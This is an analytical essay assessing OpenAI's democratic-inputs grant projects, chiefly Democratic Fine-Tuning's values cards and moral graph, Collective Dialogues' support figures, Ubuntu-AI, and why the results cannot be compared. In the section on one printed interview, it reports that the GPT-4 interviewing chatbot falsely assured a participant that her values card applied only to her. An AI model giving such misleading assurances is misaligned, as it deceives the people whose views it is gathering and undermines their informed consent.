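For Democratic Fine-Tuning, the Meaning Alignment Institute recruited 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the procedure. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

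The interview is meant to elicit values in a narrow sense that Klingefjord and colleagues take from the philosopher Charles Taylor: "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend. You check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for the conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake.

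A values card lists several criteria of this kind under a title and a short instruction. The card "Igniting Curiosity" instructs the chatbot to spark genuine curiosity in the user. Its criteria include opportunities to guide users towards their passions and moments when their eyes light up with interest. A chatbot that only reads text can't observe the second. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that participants describe how they would respond themselves, and the best values for an AI may be different.

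Many people start with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot then asks about a choice they have made, or about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this makes the results harder to manipulate, because anyone can pick up a slogan from a speech, but people can describe what they attend to in a choice only if they have some experience of choosing that way. This protects against well-meaning people who repeat slogans, but the researchers don't claim that it would stop a determined liar.

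They also argue that cards prevent false agreement. People who value "honesty" may mean different things by it. One may try to match claims to the evidence, another to avoid being misunderstood, and a third to speak in line with their feelings. Each of these gets its own card. The cards are also detailed enough to guide a model, unlike a principle they quote from Anthropic's experiment with public input: "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

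One interview, printed in full, shows both the strength of the method and a problem with it. The participant began by writing that the girl considering an abortion should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. Later she recalled that in college she had thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said that her faith had matured since then and that she now thinks more about how others would feel. These later answers are much more informative than her opening statement.

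The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", instructs ChatGPT to "help the user adhere to their religious beliefs". She objected that the instruction should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. She eventually accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians".

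That assurance was misleading, since the purpose of the process is to combine everyone's cards into one target for training a model. The printed card also leaves out her condition, so it endorses something she had explicitly rejected, and it omits her view that abortion is murder. Klingefjord and colleagues would probably count this second omission as a success, because they regard such statements as ideology and want the values underneath. But she was also making a moral judgment about what the girl may do, and a values card can't record one. Some of the agreement found with this method may come from leaving out the parts of people's views that are hardest to reconcile. That may be fine for an assistant that helps the girl think, but the card doesn't settle whether the assistant should help her find a clinic.

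### Which value is wiser?

Many participants described similar values, so the software compared each new card with the existing ones. If GPT-4 classified two cards as the same, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it fitted. After merging, 85 cards remained.

The team then needed to know how the values related to each other. GPT-4 picked out pairs of cards that might be less and more wise versions of the same concern, and wrote short stories about people who move from one to the other. In one story, the narrator believes in discipline but feels exhausted and uninspired. A conversation about astronomy leads to hours of happy research, and the narrator concludes that curiosity is a better and more sustainable way to grow.

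Each participant read three such stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph got a link from the first value to the second for a particular context, in this case "When motivation is an issue".

A value $v_a$ is "wiser" than another value $v_b$ in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by $v_a$ no longer needs $v_b$ there. This could be because $v_a$ clarifies what was important about $v_b$, or because it balances $v_b$ with other values. A change of priorities doesn't make one value wiser than another. For instance, participants considered neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other.

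Formally, a moral graph is a collection

$$G_m = (S, C, U, V, E)$$

with the following parts:

- $S$ is the set of scenarios in which it is unclear how a model should behave, such as the girl's question.
- $C$ is the set of moral contexts, which are short descriptions of what matters morally in a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress".
- $U$ is the set of participants.
- $V$ is the set of values cards, after merging.
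- $E$ is the set of links, or edges. Each one records that a participant considers one value wiser than another in a context from $C$. The final graph keeps the links that a majority supports.

As a function, the process takes scenarios and people $(S, U)$ from researchers and returns contexts, cards and links $(C, V, E)$. This notation leaves out GPT-4, which conducted the interviews, helped merge the cards and wrote the stories. A language model also wrote the contexts.

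The final graph has 85 cards and 100 links. To find the winning values for each context, the team used PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. In one common form, the score of card $v$ is

$$r(v) = (1 - d) + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{L(u)}$$

The sum covers every card $u$ that links to $v$, and $L(u)$ is the number of links from $u$, so a card with two outgoing links divides its score between them. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85.

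Take four cards in one context. Participants consider C wiser than A, C wiser than B, and D wiser than C.

| Card | Links from | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| B | none | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| C | A, B | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) | 0.405 |
| D | C | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 | 0.494 |

If the team only counted links, C would rank first, with two links to D's one. PageRank puts D first because D improves on a value that itself improves on two others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals. Nobody has to compare D with A directly, but the method works only if judgments of wisdom carry over from one link to the next. The team thinks this assumption needs more research.

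In the example, removing just the link from C to D lowers D's score to 0.15, and C wins. The team's graph has 100 links among 85 cards, an average of about 1.2 incoming links per card, so the positions of many cards probably depend on one or two majority votes.

Those votes were about stories that GPT-4 had written to make the change seem plausible. It could just as easily have written the reverse story, in which someone who drops every hobby once the novelty wears off discovers through daily piano practice how satisfying discipline can be. A reader could reasonably agree that both narrators became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the model could bias the process, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real stories from participants' conversations instead. Another option would be to show some participants the reverse story, which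 would measure the effect directly.

Some conflicts remain. The graph contained one small cycle, in which following the links from each value to a wiser one leads back to the start. The team ignored those links when it ranked the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues expect more cycles on questions where one side's gain is the other's loss. They suggest settling such questions by a vote, or giving different users different models.

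### Paying artists for their designs

Ubuntu-AI, the University of Michigan project, is about the data that a model learns from. As Teddy Lee explained in OpenAI's 2024 talk, artists in Africa provide images and written descriptions of their work, and AI developers can pay the artists to use this material. Moats and Ganguly, who interviewed a member of the team, describe an image generator trained with the artists' consent. Its design should allow each generated picture to be traced to the artists whose work it draws on, who could then be credited or paid.

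The Washington and Meaning Alignment projects both try to provide grounds for preferring one reply to another. Ubuntu-AI's product is an arrangement covering what artists hand over, what developers may do with it, and what the artists get in return. It provides no grounds for preferring one picture to another, which is odd given that the call for proposals had restricted its policy questions to how models behave.

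In the same talk, Lee distinguished four possible meanings of democratising AI: wider access to it, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and shared decisions about it. Ubuntu-AI is mostly about profits, while the other teams worked mostly on decisions. In its January summary, OpenAI described the payments as an incentive to participate, but for a weaver whose patterns help a company sell pictures, they are more like royalties.

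Even when a picture can be traced to its sources, someone must still decide how to divide the money it earns. Suppose a picture earns $9 and draws on baskets by three weavers. Each could get $3, or the weaver whose basket contributed most could get more. If the whole village has used the pattern for generations, perhaps it should get a share too. According to OpenAI's transcript of the Demo Day, a speaker for Ubuntu-AI used an Ethiopian basket as an example and said that the model should stay anchored in those who produce the value. The speaker counted the natural surroundings among them, which makes the division even harder.

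Lee considered shared decisions the most important of the four, because whoever makes the decisions can change the other three. If a platform's owner can cut the rates at will, the artists share in the profits only as long as the owner wants them to.

### A request that nobody foresaw

No team prepared for a user who writes, "My father gave my brother his bank password, and now money keeps disappearing. Dad won't hear a word against him. What should I do?"

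A developer using the case repository might find the guest's case, which also involves someone who takes advantage of a favour. The experts' dimensions would suggest asking where the family lives, how much money is missing, and whether the father understands what is happening. The judgments on the guest's case would show which types of reply people found appropriate, but they concern a different crime and relationship. Feng and colleagues propose adding a new case to the repository when it has no close precedent, and their poster leaves how to handle such requests to future work. Until someone has judged the new case, the model would have to rely on the general rules that the repository is meant to supplement.

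A language model using the moral graph would first describe the context, perhaps as advising someone in distress, and then look up the winning card for the closest context in the graph. One criterion from the interviews is whether the AI can help a person find people in their life "with more wisdom and life experience". A chatbot following it might ask whether there is an aunt or an old friend the father would listen to. That would be a good question, and nothing in the guest's case would have prompted it. But the card wouldn't help the model decide whether to call the missing money theft, or whether to suggest contacting the bank today.

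Ubuntu-AI has no bearing on this conversation, but it would if the user asked for a wedding invitation with a pattern like the one on an Ethiopian basket. The arrangement would cover whose designs the system may use and whom it should credit or pay, but not whether the system should draw the pattern if the weavers use it only for funerals.

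## How did each team judge its own process, and what do the figures mean?

Most of the teams with a published score had asked people whether they approved of something. Sometimes this was a text, and sometimes it was the experience of taking part. Here are the figures for nine teams. (Inclusive.AI compared voting methods with one another, which gives a different kind of result.)

| Team | Participants | Topic | Outcome measure | Question | Result |
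|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | Three runs with 1,500, 1,600 and 1,600 Americans | Medical advice; wars and conflicts; vaccines | Support for the final policy | Whether they support the policy (exact wording not found) | 75%, 81% and 78% overall; 70%, 75% and 72% in the least supportive group |
| | | | Opinion of the process | "This experience was enjoyable or meaningful"; "I would trust this process to create a policy which reflects informed public consensus" | 87% agreed that it was enjoyable or meaningful; 75% trusted it |
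| Democratic Fine-Tuning | 500 Americans | Replies to three prompts, on abortion, parenting and the Capitol riot | Feeling represented; fairness of the moral graph | "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?"; whether their value had a fair position in the graph | 89.1% felt well represented; 89% thought the graph fair |
| Generative Social Choice | 100 Americans for the slate and 100 others to check it (short of 500) | Personalisation of chatbots | Fit between a statement and a person's own opinion | "To what extent does this statement capture your full opinion regarding chatbot personalization?" | 75% "perfectly", 18% "mostly" |
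| Aligned | 680 | Guidelines for AI | Support for the constitution | Exact wording not found | 93% |
| Recursive Public | 528 in an international group, 327 young people, 212 in Taiwan | Priorities for governing AI; human rights and local culture | Number of statements with at least 70% agreement | Agree, disagree or pass on each statement | 307 of 389; 2 of 51; 43 of 75 |
| Case Law for AI Policy | 20 legal experts in workshops (short of 500) | Legal advice | No approval measure found | Which kinds of reply are appropriate | 25 dimensions, limited consensus on replies |
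| Deliberation at Scale | No figure found | AI policy | Belief that the public can help guide AI | Exact wording not found | Rose after taking part; no figure found |
| Rappler | No figure found | Rules for AI | None found | None found | At least 95 policy ideas; no score found |
| Ubuntu-AI | No figure found | African artists' designs | None found | None found | No figure found |

Recursive Public passed 1,000 participants only by combining three groups that did not all discuss the same question. In its January summary, OpenAI acknowledged that most teams had serious trouble recruiting people across the digital divide, so even the larger samples probably consist mainly of people comfortable online.

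### What a "yes" means

Suppose the committee from the courtyard example proposes closing the yard at 11 p.m. and asks two residents about it. Ines votes for the proposal because she is afraid of ending up with 9 p.m., but she would like the yard open all night, so the proposal captures her opinion poorly. She enjoyed the meeting because she got to know her neighbours. Karl also votes for 11 p.m., which is exactly what he wants, but he found the meeting unbearable.

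The committee can truthfully report 100% support, 50% satisfaction and 50% fit, and the satisfied resident isn't the one whose opinion the proposal fits.

The same differences separate three of the main figures in the table. The 81% for the policy on wars measures support for a text, which people can give while disliking several of its 15 clauses. The 87% for Collective Dialogues measures satisfaction with taking part. The 93% for the Harvard slate combines the "perfectly" and "mostly" answers about how well a statement fit a person's own view. The 93% and 81% don't show that the slate did better than the policy, because nobody asked the Harvard participants whether they wanted a chatbot to follow all five statements, or the Remesh participants whether the policy captured their full opinion.

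### Support for a policy

In Collective Dialogues, the people who voted on each finished policy were not judging their own work, which is a clear advantage over a simple satisfaction survey.

Konya and colleagues found at least 70% support in every group they measured. On vaccines, support was 87% among Democrats and 72% among Republicans, the least supportive group. On wars, the lowest figure was 75%, among people with a religion other than Christianity. On medical advice, four groups tied for the lowest at 70%: women, non-religious people, Black participants and people with no more than a high school education. Each group had at least 100 members, but the margin of error for the smallest could still be about 9 points.

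That is good evidence that a small team, spending roughly $10,000 per run on recruitment, can produce a text on a divisive subject that most people on both sides accept. But some of the agreement comes from clauses that few people would oppose. In the vaccine policy, 94% wanted the AI always to suggest seeing a medical professional, while 64% supported the clause on what to do when there is no medical consensus, which is closer to the actual dispute.

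The support figures also depend on when the team asked. In the last dialogue, participants said whether they supported a policy, rated each of its clauses, and then said again whether they supported the whole policy. Support rose every time, and Konya and colleagues treat this change of mind as basic evidence of deliberation.

They may be right. Someone who has read a policy clause by clause knows it much better than someone who has skimmed it, and an undecided reader may have found nothing to object to. But a person who has just approved a dozen clauses may also approve the whole to be consistent. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have needed a group that answered twice and did something else in between.

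The policy's wording didn't change, so the increase can't reflect a better text. In the team's outline for the final dialogue, participants vote on the whole policy after voting on its clauses, so the published figures of 75–81% are presumably the later, higher ones. Another team could have got a lower score for an identical policy by asking about the whole policy before the clauses.

Who answers matters at least as much. The participants were considerably more optimistic about AI than respondents to a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, and optimists were more likely to support the policy. These are the percentages for medical advice:

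| Feeling about AI | Pew survey | Final dialogue | Supported the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10 | 31 | 87 |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36 | 43 | 78 |
| More concerned than excited | 52 | 26 | 54 |

Overall support is about 75% using the shares in the team's sample (0.31 × 87 + 0.43 × 78 + 0.26 × 54) and about 66% using Pew's shares, scaled up slightly because they add to 98. Konya and colleagues also say the sample may overestimate support, by up to 10 points.

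This correction assumes that only excitement about AI needs adjusting for, which is doubtful. The sample also had too many people whose education ended at high school, and they supported the medical policy less than graduates did. Adjusting for education alone would raise support by one or two percentage points, so the true figure could be somewhat above 66%. I would not treat the difference between 75% for one policy and 81% for another as meaningful without knowing who answered.

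Wording can also affect the figures. All three policies include a clause saying that the guidelines need regular updates. The clause in the medical policy, which describes "a dynamic framework", got 74%. The clause in the policy on wars, which says that the guidelines are not complete and that people should hear about changes promptly, got 92%. The topic and the voters also differed, so wording may explain only part of the 18-point difference. Still, a team that wants a higher score has a reason to try several versions.

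A percentage also doesn't show how strongly people feel. According to OpenAI's summary, every session of Collective Dialogues included a small group who felt strongly that restricting the assistant's answers to certain questions was wrong, whatever the reason. A percentage of supporters counts their "no" the same as one from someone who mildly dislikes the phrasing.

Konya and colleagues added a check that didn't depend on voters. They had GPT-4 compare the clauses with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts. But it classed 73–87% of the comparisons as unrelated (first-aid instructions, for example, have nothing to do with the right to a nationality), so a fairly careless policy would probably pass this test.

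For Aligned, Shaotran and colleagues report 93% overall support. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on whether the people who approved the guidelines were the same people whose ratings had selected them. Suppose a platform has 100 guidelines, each of which 80% of the public would support, and 25 people rate each one. Some guidelines will score above 80% by luck. If the platform keeps the top 30, they will average about 89% in those ratings, but 80% with a new sample of people. This doesn't show that Aligned's figure is too high, but a second group of voters, like the one in Collective Dialogues, would remove the doubt.

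### Did people like taking part?

After each dialogue, the Remesh team asked participants how much they agreed with three statements about the process. Two are in the table. The third was "my contributions will find their way to the appropriate place in the final output", and on average 79% agreed with it.

The enjoyment question is easy to agree with because participants need only have found the experience enjoyable *or* meaningful. If 60% of people enjoy a session and 60% find it meaningful, between 60% and 100% could agree, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

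Participants answered the trust question after hearing an explanation of the whole process, but they had seen only one stage of it, so their answers partly reflected trust in the description. Trust was 69% after the first dialogue, 76% after the second and 82% after the third, when participants had a finished policy to consider. The overall figure of 75% seems to be a simple average of the three. Counting each participant equally would give about 79%, because the third dialogues had many more participants.

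People who leave early don't answer questions at the end, so a tedious process can get a better score by driving away the people it bores. About 90% of those recruited for each dialogue completed it, which is a good rate. Of those who finished, 87% called the experience enjoyable or meaningful. If none of the others would have agreed, the figure for everyone recruited would be 78%. With a completion rate of 50%, it could be as low as 44%.

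Democratic Fine-Tuning asked participants some similar questions. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the experiment, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained respect for people across the political divide. A good interview could plausibly have these effects. The report also warns unusually directly that participants had judged only the process, without using a model trained on the graph, and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences some of them disliked.

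That warning applies to most of the figures in the table. Ines may like the meeting less after a summer with the gate locked at eleven. OpenAI also noted that many teams found opinions changed frequently, even from day to day, so a survey on a single day can't show which answers would last.

### Does the result fit a person's own view?

The 89.1% for Democratic Fine-Tuning appears to come from the question about whether the values people submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or 5 as agreement.

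Participants could edit their values card until they were satisfied with it, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The result is still useful because a chatbot that regularly misunderstood people would have scored lower, and 97% of participants managed to produce a card. People who began with an ideological slogan were also about as satisfied as the rest, which is evidence against the worry that they would feel tricked out of their opinions. But the question was only about each person's own card, so the score doesn't measure how well the graph ranked the cards.

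The 89% for fairness is based on participants who each saw only three of the 85 values in the graph. The team showed each participant their own value and two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position.

An appendix describes what seems to be the same 89% differently, as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. This would be a much stronger result, because people can think they lost fairly and still prefer their own value. The abstract and the main results both describe the figure as a judgment of fairness, so that is the safer reading.

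The Harvard team tested fit on people who had not helped write the slate, so pride of authorship could not affect the ratings. In *Generative Social Choice*, a fresh sample of 100 people rated all five statements, and the team then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. The 93% refers to these assigned statements. Nobody had rated another statement higher than the one they were assigned.

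A person counts as well represented if any one of the five statements captures their opinion. A slate is meant to work this way, but it makes a high percentage easier to reach. Suppose each statement satisfied a random 40% of people, independently of the others. About 8% of people (0.6⁵) would like none of the five, so 92% would like at least one. A single policy would have to satisfy 92% of people by itself to get the same score. This is only an illustration, because the real statements overlap a great deal.

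The figures give some evidence about fairness. A complaint would be justified only if at least 20 of the 100 people shared it. The 75 people who said their statement fitted "perfectly" couldn't prefer another, so at least 20 of the remaining 25, 18 of whom had answered "mostly", would all have to rate the same new statement higher. The team considers this unlikely, and the seven least satisfied people support that view because their objections were quite different. Some didn't trust companies to respect privacy settings, while others thought the benefits of sharing data outweighed the risks.

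It is harder to tell how much of the 93% is due to the method. One of GPT-4's ready-made sample statements said that chatbots should always offer a way to opt out of personalisation. In the first group, 49 of 100 people said it captured their full opinion "perfectly". The team warns against comparing this directly with the second group's ratings, because the first group had spent much longer thinking about examples and writing down their views. People who have just worked out a detailed opinion may be harder to satisfy with a short statement, so when they were asked could have affected their ratings here too.

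A later version of the paper includes a better comparison. Participants rated the team's slate and a baseline slate on a finer scale, and the team again assigned each person to a statement. For the team's slate, 84 of 100 people said their statement captured their viewpoint "exceptionally" or "excellently", compared with 78 for the baseline. Anyone who saw only the 84 would greatly overestimate what the team's method had added.

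### Measures that did not ask for approval

Recursive Public counted how many statements drew broad agreement, not how many participants were satisfied. Devine and colleagues found that in the international discussion of priorities, 307 of 389 statements (79%) had at least 70% agreement. In the young people's discussion of regional and cultural differences, only 2 of 51 statements (4%) did. In Taiwan's discussion of human rights and local culture, 43 of 75 (57%) did.

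All three groups used Polis but had very different shares of agreed statements, so the share is not a score for the process. It mostly reflects what people were discussing, and an organiser can raise it by adding statements that nobody opposes. The 389 statements also include some with five or fewer votes, where 70% agreement may mean four people. The counts show that people who agree on broad priorities can disagree sharply about a specific rule, which is useful to know before asking a company to act on the priorities. They don't show how common either view is among the public. In the international group, for example, 52% of participants were from the UK, about 65% were men, and half worked in or around AI.

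Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether values cards from one situation would be useful in another. They asked participants which of six cards would be wise to apply to the prompt they had chosen. Participants picked cards written for that prompt 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other prompts 38.3% of the time. The team takes this as evidence that the values generalise, but such similar figures could also mean that the cards are too general to fit any one situation well. The software had also chosen the six cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which would make the two figures more alike in any case.

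The team also tested whether the graph ranks the values of people with expertise highly. For the abortion prompt, it treated relevant life experience as expertise and used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. As the team added more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a plain count of votes.

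This comes closer to testing the output than any satisfaction score does, because it compares the result with a standard that doesn't depend on the participants' approval. But it covers only one value on one prompt. And although someone who has considered an abortion knows what kind of advice helps in that situation, opponents of abortion are unlikely to accept that this knowledge settles what the advice should be.

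For comparison, the team also surveyed participants in two Polis discussions with 300 Americans each, one repeating Anthropic's experiment with public input and one using the abortion prompt. Democratic Fine-Tuning scored higher on every question that the team considered relevant. This is more informative than the 89.1% alone because it shows that people don't rate every process equally highly. But the questions suit Democratic Fine-Tuning better than Polis. Its interviews end with a card that the participant has approved, while someone on Polis can spend the whole session voting on other people's statements and never submit a value of their own.

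## Why did ten parallel experiments produce no comparable evidence?

Two blocks of flats try different ways of settling disputes. The first holds an evening of discussion about courtyard hours, and 85% of its residents support the result. The second uses a voting app to decide about parking, and 70% support the result. Here are two explanations for the gap, in percentage points:

| | Discussion is better | The app is better |
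|---|---|---|
| Support for a parking rule made with the app | 70 | 70 |
| Effect of discussion instead of the app | +15 | −5 |
| Effect of courtyard hours instead of parking | 0 | +20 |
| Predicted support in the first block | 85 | 85 |

Both explanations fit the results exactly, but they lead to different choices of method. Asking more residents would not help, because the first block used only discussion and the second used only the app. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes vary together, so their effects can't be separated using the data.

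The grant programme had the same problem with more causes. Team $t$'s result can be written as

$$y_t = \mu + m_t + p_t + q_t + f_t + w_t + e_t$$

Here $\mu$ is a common baseline, and the other terms are the effects of the method ($m$), the population ($p$), the policy question ($q$), the facilitators ($f$), the wording of the survey ($w$) and chance ($e$). The difference between two teams is then

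$$y_1 - y_2 = (m_1 - m_2) + (p_1 - p_2) + (q_1 - q_2) + (f_1 - f_2) + (w_1 - w_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

A larger sample shrinks only the last bracketed term. To estimate the effect of the method, researchers have to know the four middle terms or design the experiments so that those terms are zero.

If each of the ten teams has its own value for all five factors, there are nine differences to estimate per factor, plus the baseline. That makes 46 unknowns and ten results. Several teams recruited Americans, which slightly reduces the number of unknowns. But the outcomes also differed, since $y$ was support for a text in one experiment and satisfaction with an interview in another. The equation also leaves out the effects of combining factors. For example, an interview about life experience may suit a question about abortion much better than a question about how to rank medical sources.

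Teams generally facilitated the methods they had designed themselves, so a process may have gone well because its inventors knew it thoroughly and cared about it. Even the comparison between Democratic Fine-Tuning and Polis, which came closest to a direct test of two methods, was done by people who had invented one of them.

### The same process on three topics

Collective Dialogues is a partial exception because Konya and colleagues used the same five steps, recruiting website and target population for all three topics. Final support was 75% for the policy on medical advice, 78% for the one on vaccines and 81% for the one on wars and conflicts.

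They recruited 1,000 people for each final vote, and around 900 finished. The standard error of the difference between the highest and lowest figures, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{900} + \frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{900}} \approx 0.0195$$

or just under 2 points. The gap of 6 points is therefore about three standard errors. With random samples, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred tries, even after allowing for the fact that it is the largest of three.

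Differences in who answered probably explain little of the gap in support between the policies. The samples for medical advice and wars had almost the same mix of attitudes to AI. Applying the medical policy's support rates to the mix in the wars sample changes total support by about a tenth of a point. A similar adjustment for education changes it by less than half a point. The samples could still differ in something the team didn't measure.

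Changing the topic and the resulting policy can apparently move support by several points, even when the method stays the same. The experts and the facilitators' editing decisions also changed between runs, so the difference can't be attributed to the topic alone. At the Demo Day in September 2023, the team said that the lowest support in any group was 70%, which matches the figure for the medical policy. According to OpenAI's transcript, the speaker wondered whether the issue hadn't been contentious enough, and said the next ones would be "maximally contentious". Both later policies got more support. Perhaps people disagree less about what a chatbot should say about vaccines than about vaccines themselves, or perhaps the facilitators had become better at writing policies that people accept.

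If one process can vary by 6 points, a 6-point lead for one team over another is not evidence that its method is better. Larger leads aren't reliable evidence either, because support also depends on participants' attitudes toward AI. Aligned's 93% is 12 points above the best figure for Collective Dialogues, but support for the medical policy differed by about 21 points with the same text and method. It was 87% among people excited about AI and about 66% after adjusting the sample to match the attitudes in the Pew survey.

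### How the programme tied the causes together

OpenAI let teams choose their questions, so few of them worked on the same one. Even when two teams chose the same item, on medical, financial and legal advice, Collective Dialogues took the medical part and the University of Washington team took the legal part. Anyone comparing the policy from one with the case repository from the other would first have to guess how much people's views on medical advice differ from their views on legal advice.

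The selection committee looked for varied backgrounds and approaches, which tied each method to a particular kind of expertise. Specialists in social choice theory built the slate, journalists ran the focus groups, and a team that included a professor of peace studies ran the collective dialogues. If the journalists had tried the slate and the theorists had run focus groups, the results might have shown how much the expertise mattered.

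The teams had little time for such exchanges in fourteen weeks, since one team can't test another's software while the other is still writing it. Inclusive.AI did set out to compare methods, but it also ran short of time. It compared quadratic voting with a weighted form of ranked voting, both using tokens, which the team handed out either in equal shares or in an 80–20 split. In quadratic voting, a person's votes equal the square root of the tokens they spend, so four tokens buy two votes and sixteen buy four. This limits the power of people with many tokens.

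A speaker for the team said at the Demo Day that adding more options would have meant 16 experimental conditions, which was impossible in the time available. It would also have required far more participants. With 500 participants split among 16 conditions, each would have about 31, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points.

OpenAI didn't provide a shared pool of participants, and money was probably not the main obstacle. Collective Dialogues spent $6 to $8 per participant on recruitment. At that price, 500 people for each of ten teams would have cost $30,000 to $40,000 of the $1 million fund. The more serious difficulty is that a common pool could have served only some of the teams. An American pool would have been no use to Rappler in the Philippines or to Ubuntu-AI, and OpenAI wanted to hear from people outside the usual online samples.

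Many of the projects could have shared one outcome measure, the behaviour of a model changed to follow their recommendations. OpenAI had restricted the policy questions with such A/B tests in mind. But it reported no test of this kind in its January summary, and neither did Teddy Lee in a talk about the work three months later. Lee said that the Democratic Fine-Tuning team was trying to train a model on its moral graph. He suggested measuring the model's values before and after training, but made clear that this was only an idea. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a test of models based on the ten teams' outputs since then.

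### Process cards and run reports

The programme standardised only how teams described their work. Aviv Ovadya, one of its advisers, had been developing "process cards" before the grants began. He modelled them on model cards, short documents in which developers explain what a machine-learning model is for and how well it works. A process card describes a procedure, and a run report records what happened when somebody used it. For Democratic Fine-Tuning, the card would explain how to build a moral graph, and the run report would describe how 500 Americans built one.

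Ovadya said at the Demo Day that without such forms, the teams might have worked in complete isolation and each sent OpenAI a report at the end. An AI company needs to know what goes into a process, what comes out, and where it might fit among the company's existing decisions. The teams' documents went into a shared "process hub", which he said helped identify where one team's process might replace part of another's.

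Two examples from May 2024, after the programme had ended, show what a process card can do. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* describes Talk to the City, the tool that Recursive Public used to group ideas. Social Protocols' *Process Card* describes Global Brain, an algorithm that estimates what a group would think if everyone knew all the arguments.

| | Talk to the City | Global Brain |
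|---|---|---|
| Input | People's opinions on a topic, as text, recordings or survey data | Votes on posts and the replies to them |
| Output | A report that groups claims and links them to quotations | Scores for posts, and estimates of which replies change people's votes |
| Out of scope | Secure voting; complex quantitative data | Questions of preference |
| Evaluation | Errors in claims taken from one set of interviews | Simulations with artificial agents |

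The first three rows are useful to anyone choosing a tool. A reader can quickly see from them that Global Brain, in that version, was unsuitable for questions that are largely a matter of preference, such as how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

The last row is much less helpful. For Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute found problems with 26 (4.91%) of 529 claims taken from interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. For Global Brain, Social Protocols reports only that simulations gave the results it expected. Both cards have the evaluation section the form requires, but readers can't tell from them which tool works better. The Talk to the City card also gives a second error rate, of up to 10% for redundant or misfiled opinions. The two rates presumably differ because the second includes duplicates.

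Ovadya mentioned "process benchmarks", or common tests, as a step still to come, and said there was "a lot to do". A speaker for Recursive Public also wanted infrastructure for "cross-comparison" between processes with different audiences. But better infrastructure alone would not separate the effect of a process from the effect of its audience.

The forms stayed in use after the programme ended. In April 2024 Metagov, a research group that works on online self-governance, invited applications for a new round of grants, which Ovadya had helped to organise and described as partly inspired by OpenAI's. Metagov's *Request for Proposals* required each applicant to submit a process card. Grantees' tools also had to export data in a simple standard format, such as CSV. According to Metagov's *RFP* page, about $200,000 went to 14 projects, including a version of the moral graph tool for use on any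 topic, and the teams were to bring updated cards to a meeting that October.

The data format allows more comparison than the cards do. If two platforms export their raw votes in the same way, an outsider can calculate bridging support for both, even if neither team reported it. *Towards Interoperability*, by Hughes, DeSota and colleagues, proposes a shared vocabulary for exchanging such data. But the two sets of votes would still come from different people who answered different questions. Metagov chose projects partly for their novelty and likely impact, and it did not require a common outcome measure. According to Metagov's *Project Update* (2026), the group had grown to more than 30 teams and individuals by 2026 and aimed to make tools open, modular and able to work together. A newer form, the *Democratic System Card Template*, does combine description with structured questions for evaluation.

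### The lessons OpenAI drew

OpenAI's January summary presents its lessons under five headings. These are the main findings and the teams behind them:

| Finding | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| Public opinion changes often, even from day to day | "Many teams", with none named and no figures |
| People recruited online tend to be optimistic about AI | "Some teams" |
| It is hard to recruit people across the digital divide | "Most teams" |
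| Speech recognition struggles with major Philippine languages | Rappler |
| A small group may strongly oppose what the majority wants | Collective Dialogues |
| People can trust a process that combines AI with human decisions | Collective Dialogues |
| Voting methods that register strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say seem fairer | Inclusive.AI |
| Taking part makes people more confident that the public can help guide AI | "Many teams"; Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale by name |

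Only the finding from Inclusive.AI compares methods. It compares voting rules within one project by how democratic and fair people thought they were, so it doesn't show which rule produces better decisions. Collective Dialogues always combined GPT-4 with human editing and a public vote. The team never ran a version without the AI or one without the facilitators, so its finding about trust can't show that the combination earned the trust.

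The summary's figure of 85% average support for a clause about regular updates also has a narrower basis than it seems to. It covers three differently worded clauses, all from Collective Dialogues.

The variety of the projects makes a finding more credible when the teams agree on it. If a video platform, a chatbot and a voting site all fail to reach people with poor internet access, no single design is likely to be at fault, so the finding about recruitment is among the more believable ones. The finding about changing opinions could be just as reliable, but the summary doesn't explain how the teams established it. Two random samples of 500 people can easily differ by 5 percentage points when nobody has changed their mind. Before deciding how often to consult the public, OpenAI would need to know whether the teams asked the same people twice.

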